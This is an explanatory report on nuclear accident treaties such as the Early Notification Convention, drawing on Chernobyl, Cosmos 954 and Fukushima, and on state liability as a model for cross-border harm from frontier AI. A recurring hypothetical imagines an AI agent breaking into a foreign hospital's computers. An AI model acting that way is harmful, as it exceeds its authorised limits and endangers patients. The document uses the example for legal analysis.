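# Nuclear accident conventions as a model for cross-border AI harm

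## What did the Chernobyl accident do to other countries?

Nuclear accident conventions are treaties by which states agree to warn each other of nuclear accidents, to answer other states' questions about their safety regulation, and to compensate people whom an accident harms abroad. Two of the compensation treaties date from the early 1960s, but states wrote most of the other conventions after a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Fallout reached other countries in less than three days, before any official word of the accident. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) presents governments with a related difficulty, because a failure in one country may harm people in another who had no part in designing or supervising the system. How far the nuclear treaties could serve as a model for AI depends partly on the failures that led to them.

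### From the explosion to the announcement

The accident began at 1:23 a.m. on a Saturday, during a low-power engineering test of the plant's fourth reactor. *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), attributes it to unstable operation of a reactor with design flaws. The power surged out of control, steam explosions destroyed the reactor, and radioactive material escaped for about ten days. Soviet officials knew early that the accident was serious. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl*, one of them later said that members of his safety committee were on their way within three hours and that investigators reached the plant the same afternoon.

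The wind first carried the release west and north. Sweden had about 25 stations for recording radiation from the ground, a legacy of atmospheric weapons tests, and readings at some of them began to rise on Sunday 27 April. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) dates the arrival of the first contaminated air to that day. But the institute did not start collecting the stations' data systematically until Monday, after a nuclear power plant had raised the alarm.

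That plant was Forsmark, on the coast north of Stockholm. On the morning of 28 April, its monitors detected radioactivity on employees who had only crossed open ground. *The discovery*, by the Swedish sociologist Rolf Lidskog in the Kyiv Post, puts the first alarm at 7:30, while *Deadly Meltdown* (Greenwald, 1986) puts it at 9:00. The managers suspected a leak at their own plant. They found nothing abnormal in the reactor buildings or chimneys, but they still sent away everyone the plant could spare, 600 people according to *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986) and about 800 according to Lidskog.

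The radiation institute heard of the alarm at around 10 a.m. and convened its emergency task force half an hour later. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast then reported abnormal levels too, and Finland and Denmark confirmed the same. The decisive evidence came from Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of very sensitive air filters to check whether other countries were keeping to nuclear test bans. It heard about the supposed Forsmark leak at 12:15 and analysed a filter from its Stockholm station. The proportions of radioactive isotopes pointed to a reactor accident, and weather data showed that the air had passed over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. the Swedes had ruled out their own reactors and had a list of five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion fell first on the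 Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden.

Meanwhile, Sweden asked the Soviet government for an explanation. Schmemann reported in *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* for the New York Times that a Swedish diplomat telephoned three Soviet agencies, including the ministry that ran the power stations and the committee responsible for their safety, and each told him it had no explanation. The embassy tried again in the afternoon, without success. Persson, the meteorologist who had traced the cloud, told the Kyiv Post that the denials made him fear he had caused a political crisis by mistake.

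At 9 p.m. in Moscow, more than 67 hours after the explosion, the television news carried a four-sentence government statement that the state news agency, TASS, had distributed. The government said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that measures were under way, that the victims were receiving aid, and that it had set up a commission. The statement gave no date for the accident, no estimate of the release and no advice to anyone downwind.

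The next day Soviet officials asked Sweden and West Germany how to put out a reactor fire, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster*. A spokesman for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body through which states cooperate on civil nuclear power, said that the agency first heard of the accident on 29 April, but the head of the Soviet atomic energy committee insisted that he had informed it as soon as he knew himself (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

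### What an earlier warning could have changed

Timing matters because almost everything a government can do about iodine-131 has to happen in the first days. This isotope, one of the two that gave the public most of its radiation dose, settles on pasture and within days is in the milk of cows that graze there. The thyroid gland concentrates iodine, so people who drink the milk, above all small children, receive a far higher dose to the thyroid than to the rest of the body. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so hardly any remains after a few weeks.

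Simple measures can reduce radiation doses to the thyroid. Tablets of ordinary iodine saturate the thyroid so that it absorbs less radioactive iodine, and they work best when people take them before or very soon after exposure. Farmers can keep cattle indoors on stored fodder, and authorities can stop the sale of fresh milk and leafy vegetables until laboratories have tested them. Poland organised iodine tablets promptly, and many European countries withdrew milk or changed farming practice. UNSCEAR credits these steps with reducing thyroid doses there to negligible levels. The average thyroid dose was about 1.3 milligray (a unit of absorbed radiation) across European countries outside Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. It was about 100 milligray among the more than six million people who stayed in the contaminated parts of the Soviet Union, where advice came late, especially for families with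 their own cows.

So the silence did its worst damage at home. It did less harm abroad than it might have, partly because of lucky timing. Most Swedish dairy cows were still in their winter sheds at the end of April, and the authorities only had to tell farmers to keep them there. High readings of iodine-131 in commercial milk were about a tenth of the Swedish limit, and the radiation institute never thought iodine tablets necessary. In some contaminated areas further south, herds were already at pasture, and the IAEA found in its study for the Chernobyl Forum (a joint inquiry by United Nations bodies and the three worst-hit countries) that the iodine did reach their milk.

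Moscow's silence mainly deprived neighbouring countries of time to prepare. The rain that made the area around Gävle the most contaminated in Sweden fell on the Monday and the Tuesday morning, at least two days after the explosion. A call from Moscow on the Saturday would not have prevented the contamination, but it would have let the authorities test milk and grass from the first hour and spared Forsmark an evacuation and a morning's search for a nonexistent leak. Sweden also had exceptional filters, built for another purpose. A country without them would have had to wait for a warning from Moscow or Stockholm.

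The accident also damaged public confidence. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection took up to 2,000 telephone calls a day, and many other callers never got through. Pharmacies reported higher sales of iodine pills, although officials repeatedly said that nobody needed them. The institute published its data as they came in and then had to revise its early estimates. It admitted that openness did not always make people believe it.

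### Fallout and farming losses abroad

The second important isotope, caesium-137, takes thirty years to lose half its radioactivity and accounts for nearly all of the lasting damage. UNSCEAR estimates that the reactor released about 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and about 85 of caesium-137. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a petabecquerel is a million billion becquerels.) Scientists use caesium to map the fallout because it is easy to measure.

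The IAEA estimates that more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe received over 40,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, with 71 per cent of that area in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine and about 58,000 square kilometres in other countries. UNSCEAR, using a slightly lower threshold, gives 45,000 square kilometres outside the Soviet Union, an area about the size of Estonia. The two figures do not quite match, but by either estimate at least a fifth of the seriously contaminated land was outside the Soviet Union. Where the caesium fell depended on rain, so some Swedish districts received more than a hundred times the average deposit from all past weapons tests, while the far north of the country received very little.

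The heaviest Swedish losses fell on reindeer herding, the main livelihood of the Sami people in those regions. Reindeer feed largely on lichen, which accumulates caesium. Lidskog, in the Kyiv Post, reports that 27,000 of the 36,000 animals that Sweden slaughtered in 1986 exceeded the permitted level and had to be thrown away, and that herders discarded more than 200,000 over the following decade. The Swedish government paid compensation worth roughly €200 million in today's money. Sweden also lost foreign tourists, according to the radiation institute, partly because newspapers abroad had exaggerated the danger.

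Caesium from Chernobyl, some 2,000 kilometres away, settled in Britain's upland peat and continued to contaminate the sheep that grazed there. The government at first restricted 9,800 holdings with more than four million sheep, according to a statement by the Welsh health minister, Griffiths (2012). Under a scheme called Mark and Release, officials tested live animals to keep meat with more than 1,000 becquerels per kilogram out of the shops. Northern Ireland dropped the scheme in 2000 and Scotland in 2010. The last 335 farms, all but eight of them in North Wales, were under controls for 26 years, until 1 June 2012, the date given in the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*.

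### Why nobody can give a firm number of deaths

All of these figures rest on measurements of soil, milk or meat. Doctors could count the early deaths, which were all among people who had been at the site. Two workers died in the immediate aftermath, and 28 of the 134 plant staff and emergency workers with acute radiation sickness died of it.

Most later deaths from cancer cannot be counted, because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other. Researchers instead estimate them by adding up the doses across a population and multiplying the total by an assumed risk per unit of dose. UNSCEAR puts the average dose for the 500 million people in the rest of Europe at 0.3 millisieverts (the unit for the effect of radiation on the whole body) over twenty years, compared with 2.4 millisieverts every year from natural background radiation. Summed over so many people, these small doses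 come to about as much as the total dose in Belarus, Ukraine and the affected regions of Russia. Researchers who assume that risk is exactly proportional to dose, however small the dose, will therefore project many deaths abroad, while those who doubt that assumption at such low levels will project few or decline to give a number.

In 2005, WHO's *Chernobyl* reported that the Chernobyl Forum expected about 2,200 deaths over the lifetimes of more than 200,000 emergency and recovery workers. For Sweden, Lidskog cites an estimate of around 300 additional cancer cases over many decades. Both figures are calculations, and no one will ever be able to identify the individual patients. This is a problem for any compensation system that requires victims to prove what caused their illness.

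### Warning, prevention, compensation

No world parliament can impose rules on states, so a treaty binds only its parties, the states and organisations that have agreed to be bound and for which it is in force. Negotiators first adopt a text. Governments then sign it, which in most cases only signals an intention to join. A state's duties begin once it has ratified the treaty, or acceded to it later, and the treaty has entered into force. Even a state that runs nuclear reactors has no duties under a nuclear treaty it hasn't joined. Customary international law binds states without their signature, but its rules are broader and leave more room for argument. An international court can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction.

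The first treaty to come out of Chernobyl was the Early Notification Convention, which obliges states to report nuclear accidents that may affect other countries. States adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including the World Health Organization. The convention took effect for Kyrgyzstan only on 17 October 2025.

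The IAEA, founded by states in 1957, administers this convention and several of the others. It publishes safety standards and inspects nuclear material to verify that governments do not divert it to weapons, but it has no authority to shut down a dangerous reactor.

Chernobyl exposed failures of warning, prevention and compensation, and states dealt with them in separate treaties. Moscow knew about the accident for more than two days without telling anyone, and states responded with the Early Notification Convention. The reactor had known kinds of weakness and its fallout could reach half of Europe, but no treaty entitled the neighbours to question how the Soviet Union regulated it. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, states report on the safety of their nuclear power plants and question each other's reports, but this peer review includes no power to punish. The Paris Convention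 of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 already covered compensation by making the operator of a nuclear installation liable to victims abroad. Yet after Chernobyl the Swedish and British governments compensated their own farmers, and no state brought a claim against Moscow. States later linked the two conventions and raised the compensation amounts, and in 1997 they added the Supplementary Compensation Convention, with an international fund.

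### Frontier AI and harm across borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. A model that counts as frontier AI this year may not count next year, whereas a nuclear reactor stays in its category. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or acts outside its authorised limits in a way that could cause such harm.

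Transboundary harm is the legal term for damage in one state caused by an activity under the jurisdiction or control of another. Chernobyl fits this definition. The reactor, its operator and its regulator were all Soviet, so once the Swedes had identified the plant, it was clear which government should have given the warning. Cross-border AI harm can be harder to assign to one state. Suppose a company trains a model in one state, a customer runs an agent built on it in a data centre in a second, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in a third. The first state can regulate the company, and the second has the machines on its territory. Either might learn of the problem first, and either could argue that the other had the duty to warn the hospital's government.

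## Why was the Soviet Union never made to pay?

Within weeks of the accident, people across Europe wanted the Soviet Union to pay for it. On 15 May 1986, the European Parliament called for compensation for western European farmers. West Germany, which was required by its own law to compensate German farmers, demanded the money from the Soviet Union. An Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union in an Italian court for $730, and the US state of Oregon announced a bill of $73,000 for testing its air, water and vegetables. Malone collected these demands from press reports in *The Chernobyl Accident*, an early legal study of the disaster. She had no doubt that the Soviet Union was responsible under international law, but she thought recovery uncertain and enforcement "virtually impossible".

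Both judgements can be right, because a state can break a rule that nobody can enforce against it. The Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris Convention nor the Vienna Convention, so claimants could rely only on state responsibility, a state's duty under general international law to repair harm caused by its own breach of an obligation. They first had to identify which obligation the Soviet Union had breached, and the precedents were few and old.

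### The Trail smelter and the duty not to harm neighbours

The leading precedent concerned a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. Its sulphur dioxide drifted over the border and damaged timber and crops in the state of Washington. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States took the matter up with Canada. In 1935 the two governments agreed to submit the dispute to three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian, according to the award in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941).

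The tribunal's first decision, in 1938, awarded the United States $78,000 for all damage between 1932 and 1937, according to the summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. Van Dyke (2006), in *Liability and Compensation for Harm Caused by Nuclear Activities*, puts the figure at more than $350,000, apparently because it includes a payment Canada had already agreed to make for earlier damage. In its second decision, in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, provided that the harm is serious and the proof of it clear and convincing. It ordered the smelter to cause no further damage and set out a system for controlling its emissions.

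The arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air or water pollution, so they drew on United States Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. Under their rule, Canada was responsible for a private company's fumes. But the United States had to prove material damage, as Malone emphasises, and received nothing for the mere fact that the fumes had crossed the border. The tribunal could rule only because Canada had agreed to the arbitration.

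The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, set another precedent in 1949. Mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel had damaged two British warships and killed sailors. Britain did not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the court concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should have warned the ships. The court said a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights. At a United Nations conference in Stockholm in 1972, states declared a broader responsibility to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control did not damage the environment of other states, but the declaration was not binding.

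Lawyers disagreed in 1986 about what the Soviet Union owed its neighbours under international law. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, Edith Brown Weiss of Georgetown University argued from the Corfu Channel judgment that Moscow had owed them timely and adequate notice. Phillip Trimble of the University of California argued that many international lawyers wished states were responsible for cross-border pollution, but that the principle was not established outside specific treaties.

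The few earlier disputes over radioactivity did not settle the question. In 1954, fallout from an American weapons test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and its crew, and the United States paid Japan $2 million without reference to legal liability. Malone takes the payment as a sign that the United States felt legally bound to make it, but this is hard to reconcile with its care to avoid saying that it was. When Australia and New Zealand sued France over its tests in the Pacific, the court dropped the cases in 1974 because France had said it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

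### A satellite falls on Canada

Outer space was the exception, because there states had accepted strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for themselves. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state must pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage in space, the victim has to show fault. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object or procures the launch, or if the launch takes place from its territory or facilities, so it may have to pay for damage caused by a private company's rocket. The victim's government presents the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, and need not go to the launching state's courts first. If a year of negotiation brings no settlement, either side can call for a three-member claims commission, whose decision is binding only if both sides have agreed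 to be bound.

In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada searched for the pieces and early in 1979 claimed just over C$6 million. *After the Fall*, a Canadian legal analysis, explains that the government asked only for the costs it would not otherwise have had, and left out interest. Negotiations began almost a year later and took three sessions in 1980. Under the protocol of 2 April 1981, reproduced in the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs collection *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million "in full and final settlement" without expressly admitting liability.

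Canada had a treaty that the Soviet Union had also joined, a liability rule that did not require proof of fault, and identifiable wreckage on its own soil. It still took three years to recover half of its claim. In 1986, Europe's governments had no such treaty or liability rule, though they perhaps had the physical evidence.

### Why governments reserved their claims and stopped there

Britain's dealings with Moscow are the best documented. On 10 July 1986 the government formally reserved the right to claim for its own losses and those of its citizens. Eleven days later a minister told Parliament that any claim would have to wait until the government had assessed the damage, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of debates. The government gave the same answer in October 1989 (Hansard, 1989). A Foreign Office minister finally explained in 1996, after the Soviet Union had dissolved,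 that the government had found it "unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour such claims" (Hansard, 1996). British taxpayers bore the cost. Welsh farmers alone had received over £8.9 million by April 1998 (Brady, 1998, *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m*).

The most obvious obstacle was the lack of a court. The Soviet Union had never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so no country could sue it there without its consent. The United States did not accept that jurisdiction either, having withdrawn its acceptance in October 1985 after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels. Malone adds that a state that does accept the court's jurisdiction may attach reservations, often for national security, and that its opponent can rely on them too. Even a country that won a judgment would have had to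 rely on the Security Council to enforce it, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. Farmers could try their own national courts, but foreign states are usually immune there, and a farmer who won would still have needed Soviet cooperation to collect the money.

It was also unclear what a claimant would have to prove about Soviet conduct. Malone sets out three theories: a state is strictly liable for harm from ultrahazardous activities such as running a reactor, liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, or liable only if the pollution exceeded what neighbours can reasonably be expected to endure. She considered strict liability the most tenuous, because the treaties that impose it might show a general custom but could equally be exceptions to one. The uncertainty may have mattered less here, because a tribunal that required only reasonable care could well have found against Moscow.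 The operators had switched off the emergency cooling system against their own safety rules, the reactor had no containment structure, and Soviet officials themselves blamed human error.

The nature of the losses would also have made a claim difficult. Much of the damage abroad was to farmers who could not sell their milk, vegetables and livestock because of government bans. Austrian farmers asked their own government for nearly $5.5 million over its handling of vegetable sales, and Poland lost about $1 million in May 1986 alone because the European Community had banned its food. Moscow could have argued that the bans had caused these losses and that some bans were stricter than health required. Malone notes that purely economic loss was ordinarily not recoverable, although some declarations and conventions on pollution included it. Cancer claims would have been even harder because there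 were no identifiable patients.

Governments also had to consider how the same rule might apply to themselves. States with reactors had reason to be wary of strict state liability, but the fear a minister voiced was about acid rain. Sulphur from British chimneys was falling on Scandinavia, and in June 1986 the British agriculture minister acknowledged that a claim against Moscow might set a precedent for Scandinavian claims against Britain.

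### How due diligence became the standard

After Chernobyl, states had a chance to change the rules. In 1990 a standing committee of the IAEA began considering the liability of states as well as operators. But as Zeidan (2012) points out in *State Responsibility and Liability for Environmental Damage Caused by Nuclear Accidents*, the treaties that followed still leave out a state's own liability for damage abroad. The treaties do commit some public money, but only up to fixed sums.

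The International Court of Justice developed general international law further, as did the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that drafts rules for states to consider. In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the commission defined a wrongful act as conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its obligations. The state need not have intended harm, and Van Dyke stresses that failing to act can be enough.

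In the same year, the commission finished separate articles on preventing transboundary harm. They cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". A state hosting such an activity should require prior authorisation, have the risk assessed, and notify and consult the states likely to be affected. In an emergency, it should warn them without delay. The commission treated these as duties of due diligence, meaning that a state is judged on whether it took reasonable measures to prevent harm, not on whether harm occurred. Van Dyke cites a common formula for this standard, the conduct expected of a good government, and adds that more dangerous activities require more care.

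A careful state may therefore owe nothing for a disastrous accident. To address this gap, the commission adopted principles on the allocation of loss in 2006. Under these principles, victims should receive prompt and adequate compensation without having to prove fault. The operator should pay first, backed by insurance and additional funds. Neither the principles nor the articles on prevention are a treaty, so they bind states only to the extent that they reflect customary international law.

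In the Pulp Mills case, which Argentina brought against Uruguay over mills on their shared river, the court held in 2010 that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise both public and private operators. It also held that states must assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that may cause significant harm across a border. The court declared that Uruguay had breached its duty to give notice, but Argentina could not prove harmful pollution and received no money.

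The court went further in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. It said all states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. The standard of due diligence is stringent because the danger is so grave, and a state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private emitters. But the injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its loss to obtain compensation. The opinion is not binding, though states and courts will cite it as authority.

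A claim like the ones governments considered in 1986 would thus have a firmer legal basis today. Suttenberg (2016) examines a hypothetical German claim against France for the clean-up costs left over after a nuclear accident, and concludes that Germany should win, but probably only after years of complicated proceedings.

### What would a state owe if it hosts an AI developer?

In the earlier example of an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers abroad, would the state where the developer trained the model have breached any duty to the hospital's state?

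The developer's state might object that the duty to prevent transboundary harm does not cover the case. The Trail smelter award is about fumes, and the commission's articles on prevention are limited to physical consequences, a category that fits a break-in over a network badly. The Corfu Channel principle is broader, since it applies whenever a state knowingly allows its territory to be used against another state's rights. But governments disagree about whether it creates a binding duty of diligence over computer networks. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts listed it only as a voluntary norm, and in statements that the United Nations published in 2021, the United States and Britain doubted that customary law had gone further. The American view matters most because so many frontier developers are in the United States.

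*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a way round this objection through the human right to life. Courts and United Nations bodies already hold that a state must protect people from threats it did not create, such as natural disasters and life-threatening diseases. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has added that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on their own territory. The paper concludes that the same must "clearly" hold for threats to life from AI development, but "clearly" is too strong. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other states over climate change because they lived outside those states' jurisdiction. The United States has long maintained that its duties under the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights do not extend beyond its territory, and China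 has not ratified that treaty. The argument also reaches only threats to life, so it would cover an attack that stopped the hospital's ventilators but hardly one that copied its payroll.

If the duty does apply, liability depends largely on what the host state knew. Albania lost because it could not have missed the mines. A government may not know what a private laboratory's AI agents are doing, and a test of actual knowledge would give it a reason not to ask. The due diligence standard the court described in Pulp Mills leaves less room for this excuse, because a state that never required developers to report dangerous failures has not been vigilant. To protect itself from claims, a host state would therefore need assessments of serious risks before release, reports of AI incidents afterwards, and officials able to understand both.

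A host state would also have to regulate, but a claimant would struggle to show how much regulation was enough. A court can judge a reactor against published IAEA standards and a paper mill against emission limits. Frontier AI has no comparable body of agreed technical rules, so a state that did roughly what other host states did could plausibly call itself diligent. That defence would be weakest for a government that had learned of a specific danger, had the legal power to stop it and did nothing.

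The duty to warn is the easiest to apply. Once the host government knows that an agent is inside foreign computers, the reasoning in Corfu Channel supports a duty to tell the victim's government, and warning takes little effort compared with regulating an industry. If the agent runs in a data centre in another state, that state may also owe a warning. Each state is responsible for its own failure to warn, so neither can excuse itself by blaming the other.

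Harm caused by an AI agent would raise a new problem of proof. Swedish scientists could trace fallout to Chernobyl using isotopes from an air filter and a weather map, but the best evidence of what an agent did, and why, may be in the developer's logs. In Corfu Channel, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was. The government of a country whose hospital was harmed could ask for similar treatment, but it would still have to link the loss to the host state's lack of care, not just to the company's mistake.

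The injured state would also need a court that could hear its claim. The United States has never restored its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it. Unless a treaty with the injured state gave the court jurisdiction, either country could be sued there only with its consent, and both have a veto in the Security Council. The hospital cannot bring a case before the court. It could sue the developer or the customer in a national court, but that would be a claim against a company, with no AI liability treaty to support it. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) finds that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected compensation, especially for harm that crosses borders. She outlines a global compensation system but acknowledges that states competing in AI have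 little inclination to build one.

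## When must a state tell others about a nuclear accident, and do states comply?

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Sweden had at best an arguable right to a warning from Moscow. Five months later, states made this duty explicit in the Early Notification Convention. Governments have since generally reported accidents that were already obvious to others. Releases that only laboratories detect are a harder test of compliance, and no government has admitted to an accident in the best-documented case, from 2017.

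### Which accidents count

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) sets three conditions for the duty to notify. First, the accident must involve a facility or activity of a party, or of a person or company under its jurisdiction or control, so private reactors are covered too. Second, the accident must release radioactive material or be likely to. Third, the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

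The list of facilities and activities includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which is broad enough to include a reactor on a submarine or in orbit, like the one on Cosmos 954. It also includes nuclear fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and the use of radioactive substances in farming, industry, medicine and research or to power space objects. Nuclear weapons are not on the list.

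Most doubtful cases depend on the meaning of "radiological safety significance", which the negotiators left undefined, setting no dose or amount of radioactivity above which a state must report. Since Article 2 places the duty on the state responsible for the facility, its own officials judge in the first hours whether a release might reach a neighbour and whether it would matter there. Neither the neighbour nor the IAEA takes part in that decision. The words "likely", "may" and "could" favour early notification, and a government that waits for a foreign laboratory to find the fallout has waited too long. But an official who honestly expects the wind to carry the release out to sea can conclude that no duty has arisen, and one who does not want to notify can claim to have expected the same.

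Some governments thought this trigger too narrow. Italy declared in 1990 that states should report every accident, even one with no effects abroad. Saudi Arabia had taken the same position three months earlier. Their declarations are in the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

### Whom to tell, and what to tell them

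A state whose accident meets the test must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that is or may be affected. It can notify those states directly or through the IAEA. The first message gives the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. Further details must follow "promptly". The convention sets no limit in hours for either step, but the 67 hours that Moscow took in 1986 would not count as "forthwith" on any reading. The IAEA must then pass the notification on to all parties, its own member states, any other state that may be affected and the relevant international organisations.

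Article 5 lists the details a state must report, most of which Swedish officials had to work out for themselves after Chernobyl. They include the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, the likely course of the accident, the composition, quantity and height of the release, the weather, environmental measurements, and any protective measures outside the plant. A state needs to report only the data it has at the time, but it must send updates until the emergency ends. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

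Article 6 gives an affected state the right to ask for further information, and the notifying state must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. But as worded, the article applies only to a state that is already "providing information", so it does not require a government that has notified nobody to answer its neighbours' questions.

Each party must also name a contact point that is available day and night, and the IAEA keeps the list. A party with no nuclear activities of its own can ask the IAEA to study the feasibility of a radiation monitoring system if it has a nuclear neighbour that has not joined the convention.

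### Weapons and voluntary reports

Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. In response to complaints that the convention omitted weapons, China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States declared that they would voluntarily report any accident outside Article 1 that might have radiological consequences across a border. Britain repeated the promise when it ratified the convention in 1990, and said it would in practice notify others of accidents to military facilities or equipment.

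India described the convention as defective for treating nuclear-weapon states differently from other states, and ratified it in 1988 only in view of what it called their "solemn assurances". It added that it gives public declarations of policy the same weight as other international commitments. The five nuclear-weapon states had said their undertakings were voluntary, however, and the convention does not oblige them to accept India's view.

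### No penalty and, for many states, no court

The convention sets no penalty for a state that does not report an accident, and it does not give the IAEA power to investigate an unreported one. Parties that disagree about the convention's meaning or application must consult each other. If they have not settled the dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice.

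But a state may opt out of one or both of these procedures when it joins. According to Verdragenbank, more than 35 parties have opted out fully or partly, including the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Ukraine and, since 2025, Uzbekistan. An opt-out also frees the other parties from the procedure in disputes with that state. Even where both sides accept a court's jurisdiction, the one-year wait means the court could rule only after the emergency that a government should have notified other states.

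Membership, however, is nearly complete among the countries that matter most. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties, including four international organisations and all 31 countries with an operating nuclear power plant. North Korea signed in 1986 and announced that it would apply the convention provisionally, but it has never ratified it.

### How an alert travels

Notifications go to the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which has staff on call around the clock. The centre posts them on a secure website, now the Unified System for Information Exchange, that only official contact points and international organisations can access.

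The centre first authenticates and verifies each message. According to *IAEA Activities in Response to the Fukushima Accident* (IAEA, 2011), authentication confirms that a message comes from an official contact point, and verification confirms that it is clear, consistent and understood. Neither step establishes that the message is true. However, the centre can ask the World Meteorological Organization's specialised centres to calculate where a release would travel over the following 72 hours, which helps it identify the countries at risk without relying on the state that had the accident.

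The system needs regular practice. The national authorities responsible for nuclear emergencies meet every two years. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Cooperation on Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*, 268 participants from 113 countries came to the 2024 meeting. The agency also runs large international exercises and a system for sharing radiation measurements.

The public mostly knows nuclear accidents by their rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from level 1 (an anomaly) to level 7 (a major accident). Level 4 is the lowest level that counts as an accident rather than an incident. The rating does not affect whether the convention requires a state to notify others, and the country where the event happened assigns it. Ratings can lag well behind events. Japan rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on 12 March 2011 (Dalton, 2011, *Radiation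 Leak At Fukushima-Daiichi Rated INES Level 4*) and level 5 six days later (Dalton, 2011, *Fukushima Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*). The IAEA (2011) did not confirm until 12 April that Japan had submitted a provisional rating of 7, the same as Chernobyl's.

States adopted a companion treaty on emergency help, the Assistance Convention, on the same day as the Early Notification Convention. It had 128 parties in November 2023, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency* (2023). In an emergency, a party can ask other parties or the IAEA for experts, equipment or medical treatment, but it does not have to. A state that receives a request must promptly answer whether it can help, and it may decline. The IAEA keeps a register of the specialists and equipment that countries are prepared to send.

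### Europe's own alert system and the Krško alarm

European Union countries have a separate system, ECURIE, set up by a decision of December 1987. A member state must alert the European Commission when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its population from a radiological emergency, and the Commission passes the alert to the other members. The duty applies whether the accident happened on the state's own territory or the state has detected dangerous levels of radioactivity from elsewhere. Other governments can see whether a state is evacuating people or banning milk, so this trigger depends less on private judgement than one based on a forecast of how a release might affect neighbouring countries.

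The system's best-known alert came on 4 June 2008, when cooling water leaked from the main circuit of the Krško nuclear power plant in Slovenia and the operators shut the reactor down. Slovenia reported the leak, the Commission alerted every member state, and the news caused alarm across Europe for an evening, though nobody was hurt and no radioactive material escaped. Slovenian officials had made matters worse by first informing Austria on a form meant for exercises, and Austria protested.

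Slovenia had not needed to protect its population, so it was probably not obliged to raise an EU-wide alert. Some governments and journalists thought the alarm excessive. It caused some hours of worry and some embarrassment, which is minor compared with the harm of a late warning. Slovenia's use of the wrong form is more instructive, because it shows that a government willing to notify its neighbours can still confuse them, and that exercises may create an opportunity for error.

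### Fukushima: a great deal of information, none of it obligatory

The earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident struck at 05:46 UTC (14:46 in Japan) on 11 March 2011. The IAEA learned of it from its own seismic safety centre, not from Japan. The centre alerted the agency's emergency staff at 06:42, and at 07:21 they contacted the Japanese regulator, NISA. According to the agency's timeline, Japan's first formal message concerned only the Onagawa plant, further up the coast from Fukushima. The timeline gives two times for the message, 08:06 and 08:45.

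The first formal message to mention Fukushima Daiichi came at 09:45, four hours after the earthquake. Six minutes earlier, the IAEA had asked the meteorological centres to model a possible release from the plant.

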